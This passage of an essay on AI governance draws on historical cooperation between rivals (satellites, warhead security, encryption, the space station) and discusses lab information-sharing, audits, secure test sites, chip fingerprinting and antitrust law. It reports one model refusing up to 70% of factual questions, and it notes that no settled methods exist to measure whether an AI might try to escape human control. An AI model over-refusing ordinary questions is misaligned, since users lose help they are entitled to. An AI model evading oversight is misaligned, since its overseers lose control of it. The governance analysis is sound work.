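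| US-Russian warhead safety exchange | Ways to store, guard and monitor warheads and materials | Warhead designs | Both governments, under rules set in advance | 1994 to 2005, with related work until 2014 |
| Advanced Encryption Standard | The whole method of encryption | Users' keys, governments' secret methods | Any cryptographer who wanted to | Since 2001 |
| International Space Station | Modules, crew time, data needed for safety and fit | Design details that partners didn't need | Joint safety reviews | Since 1998 |

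INTELSAT began in 1964, when the United States was several years ahead in communications satellites but needed other countries to build the ground stations. Members shared the profits, and the American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes. The arrangement limited the spread of launch technology, which countries could also use for missiles.

The Europeans resented their dependence. When France and Germany built a satellite, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if it didn't compete commercially with INTELSAT. This helped persuade the Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane. The United States had protected its lead for a while by holding back the technology, but it had also given its partners a reason to stop relying on American launches. INTELSAT's members privatised it in 2001, after private satellites and undersea cables had made a shared monopoly hard to defend.

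After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists both wanted to stop anyone from stealing a warhead or the material for one. They could compare locks, sensors and inventories without discussing how a bomb worked. When Russia wouldn't let Americans into a building they had paid to secure, the Americans sometimes accepted photographs or videos as proof. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation in December 2014, after its annexation of Crimea had badly damaged relations with the United States. A similar American exchange with China began in 1994 and ended in 1999, when a congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

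The most useful idea for AI came from a related project by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002. Inspectors needed to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium, but the full measurements would have revealed secrets about the warhead. So the engineers put the detectors and a computer inside a closed box. The computer compared the readings with agreed limits, and the box showed only a green or red light.

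Each side then had to trust the box. The warhead's owner might fear that the box was secretly recording, and the inspector might fear that it was rigged to show a pass. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The three parties demonstrated prototypes but never used them in a real inspection.

Cryptographers could share much more, because a good encryption method stays secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as users keep their keys secret. In 1997, the American standards agency NIST publicly invited proposals for a new method. It published fifteen candidates, experts around the world tried to break them, and a Belgian design won. Banks, phones and governments still use it.

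But open standards can also be sabotaged. In 2006, NIST approved a way of generating random numbers that the National Security Agency had promoted. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, seven years after that warning, when leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion. Distrust of the agency persisted, and in 2018 an international standards body rejected two more of its designs.

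The International Space Station partners protect their secrets by dividing up the hardware. Each partner owns and controls its own modules, and the 1998 agreement requires it to share only the technical data needed to fit the parts together and operate them safely. The partners also depend on each other, since American solar panels supply much of the power and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia announced that it would leave after 2024, but it later agreed to stay until 2028. China was never a partner. Congress has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011, and China built its own station.

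### Where the comparisons fail

None of these partners could win a decisive race by leaving. A country that left the space station would lose access to a laboratory, while an AI lab that secretly breaks a pacing agreement might gain a lasting lead. The station's partners also depend on each other's hardware, whereas an AI lab can train a model without its rivals' help.

Some AI safety methods also make models more useful, whereas better locks on a Russian warehouse didn't help Russia build a more powerful bomb. Encryption is an even worse comparison. An encryption method can be published as long as the key stays secret, but a trained model has no equivalent of the key, so a lab that published its weights would be giving away the product.

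The older secrets also stayed valuable for decades, whereas a training method may be out of date within a year. This makes AI harder to govern, since negotiators have less time, but it could make disclosure less damaging. If the firm in the earlier example would lose 300 from a leak of current records but only 60 from a leak of year-old ones, it would accept up to a 67% risk of leaking the year-old records. Labs could deposit sealed records now and let inspectors open them later. That would expose cheating, though perhaps too late to respond to it.

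These cases are also a biased sample, because we can learn less from arrangements that never started. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the plan would have required it to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. A Chinese government that trails in AI could raise a similar objection.

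### What AI companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing the leading American labs have to a permanent channel. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced that they had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, and new capabilities that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The forum has since helped coordinate their defence against distillation.

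This kind of sharing is easy to sustain because a lab that warns others about a new way around its safeguards gives away very little, and it benefits when they warn it in turn. But the forum's agreement doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and outsiders can't see how much its members tell each other. No Chinese lab had joined the forum when its members signed the agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 and ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They used the ordinary developer interface, with some safeguards switched off, so neither had to hand over weights or training methods. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy,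 while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published unflattering results about itself and its rival on the same day, which is rare in this industry. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. So the two firms could cooperate on safety tests while in dispute over other uses. But the tests covered only models already on sale, so they couldn't have revealed a secret race.

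The White House accord covers more companies but commits them to less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the firms agreed on some in December.

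| Step for each company | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for its technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check its compliance | January 2027 |

A common deadline helps in a stag hunt because each firm can see whether the others have taken the same step. But the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and produce no findings for a year. The commitments also concern each firm's own controls, so an auditor could confirm that all six firms had met them even while they were racing as fast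 as they could.

### Neutral auditors

Rivals can use an auditor to share conclusions without sharing secrets. Each lab opens its records to the auditor in confidence. The auditor checks them against an agreed rule, such as a limit on computing power for training, and tells the other labs only whether the lab complied. If the lab may redact the report, the auditor should at least be able to say so, as METR could.

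Using the same auditor at several labs makes the results easier to compare. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But a shared auditor could leak secrets from one rival to another, even if its staff take away only what they remember. Using a separate team for each lab would reduce this risk but make it harder to notice the same fault at two companies.

Auditors also have to be independent of the companies they inspect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has had a large commercial partnership with the company since 2025, so it may find it harder to deliver bad news.

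Government testers don't depend on labs for income, but they may need the labs' permission to test. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release when companies let it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called this a "worrying precedent" (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*), and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December, a minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*). That describes its usual practice, but a lab can still opt out.

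Even an independent auditor needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that labs rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove false. An auditor can therefore confirm how much computing power a lab used more reliably than it can confirm that the resulting model is safe. This favours agreements that limit inputs such as computing power over agreements that require the model to be safe.

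### Secure sites and chips that keep records

A secure evaluation site lets evaluators test a lab's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. The lab loads its model onto offline computers in a guarded building. The evaluators run test questions there that the lab mustn't see, such as questions about nerve agents. Both sides agree beforehand on which results may leave the building, and technicians wipe the machines afterwards.

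Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, have done something similar. The agency tested Claude on a classified system, then helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency couldn't reveal nuclear secrets, and Anthropic wouldn't hand over its customers' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs that was safe to share, and they tested the filter on several hundred artificial questions. It caught about 95% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. Real users may be more devious, but the two organisations had built a working safeguard without sharing what each most wanted to protect. Rival labs don't yet have a shared site of this kind for comparing their unreleased models.

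Hardware could help inspectors find training that a lab hasn't declared. In a scheme the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each AI chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes completely if the weights change at all but can't be used to work out the weights. The lab would keep its full training records. An inspector would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the lab to show which declared training run had produced them. The lab would prove its answer by repeating a small part of that run on computers both sides trusted.

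The inspector wouldn't have to check many chips. If a lab secretly used 3% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. That holds however many thousands of chips the lab owns. But it assumes that nobody has tampered with the records and that the inspector knows about all the chips, so a lab could pass by doing the run in a hidden data centre.

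No AI agreement uses this method yet, but some of the parts exist. Advanced Nvidia chips can already run a program in a sealed mode that hides its data from the computer's owner, and can certify which program they ran. In late 2025, Nvidia also described optional software that could estimate where its chips were. It is much harder to turn such features into a system that Washington and Beijing would both trust, because China has little reason to believe a report from an American chip. Russian and American scientists worried about the box with the coloured lights for the same reason.

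### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits what labs can agree on, even if they trust one another completely. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as plain deals to limit production, without considering their benefits. They treat joint research and safety standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

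Labs can share test methods or warn each other about attacks with little legal risk, as long as they don't also exchange prices or product plans. In 2014, the American antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A promise by three leading labs to release no new model for six months would be much riskier, because a court could see it as a deal to limit production, whatever the labs' reasons.

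Regulators have reason to be suspicious. In 1969, the largest American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay cleaner cars. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the scheme. AI labs would be cooperating to be more careful, the opposite of what the carmakers were accused of, but the labs would also be delaying products, as a cartel might.

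The labs have some lawful options. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though its answer doesn't stop private parties from suing. They can also lobby together for a law that limits all of them, and obeying it wouldn't require an agreement among them.
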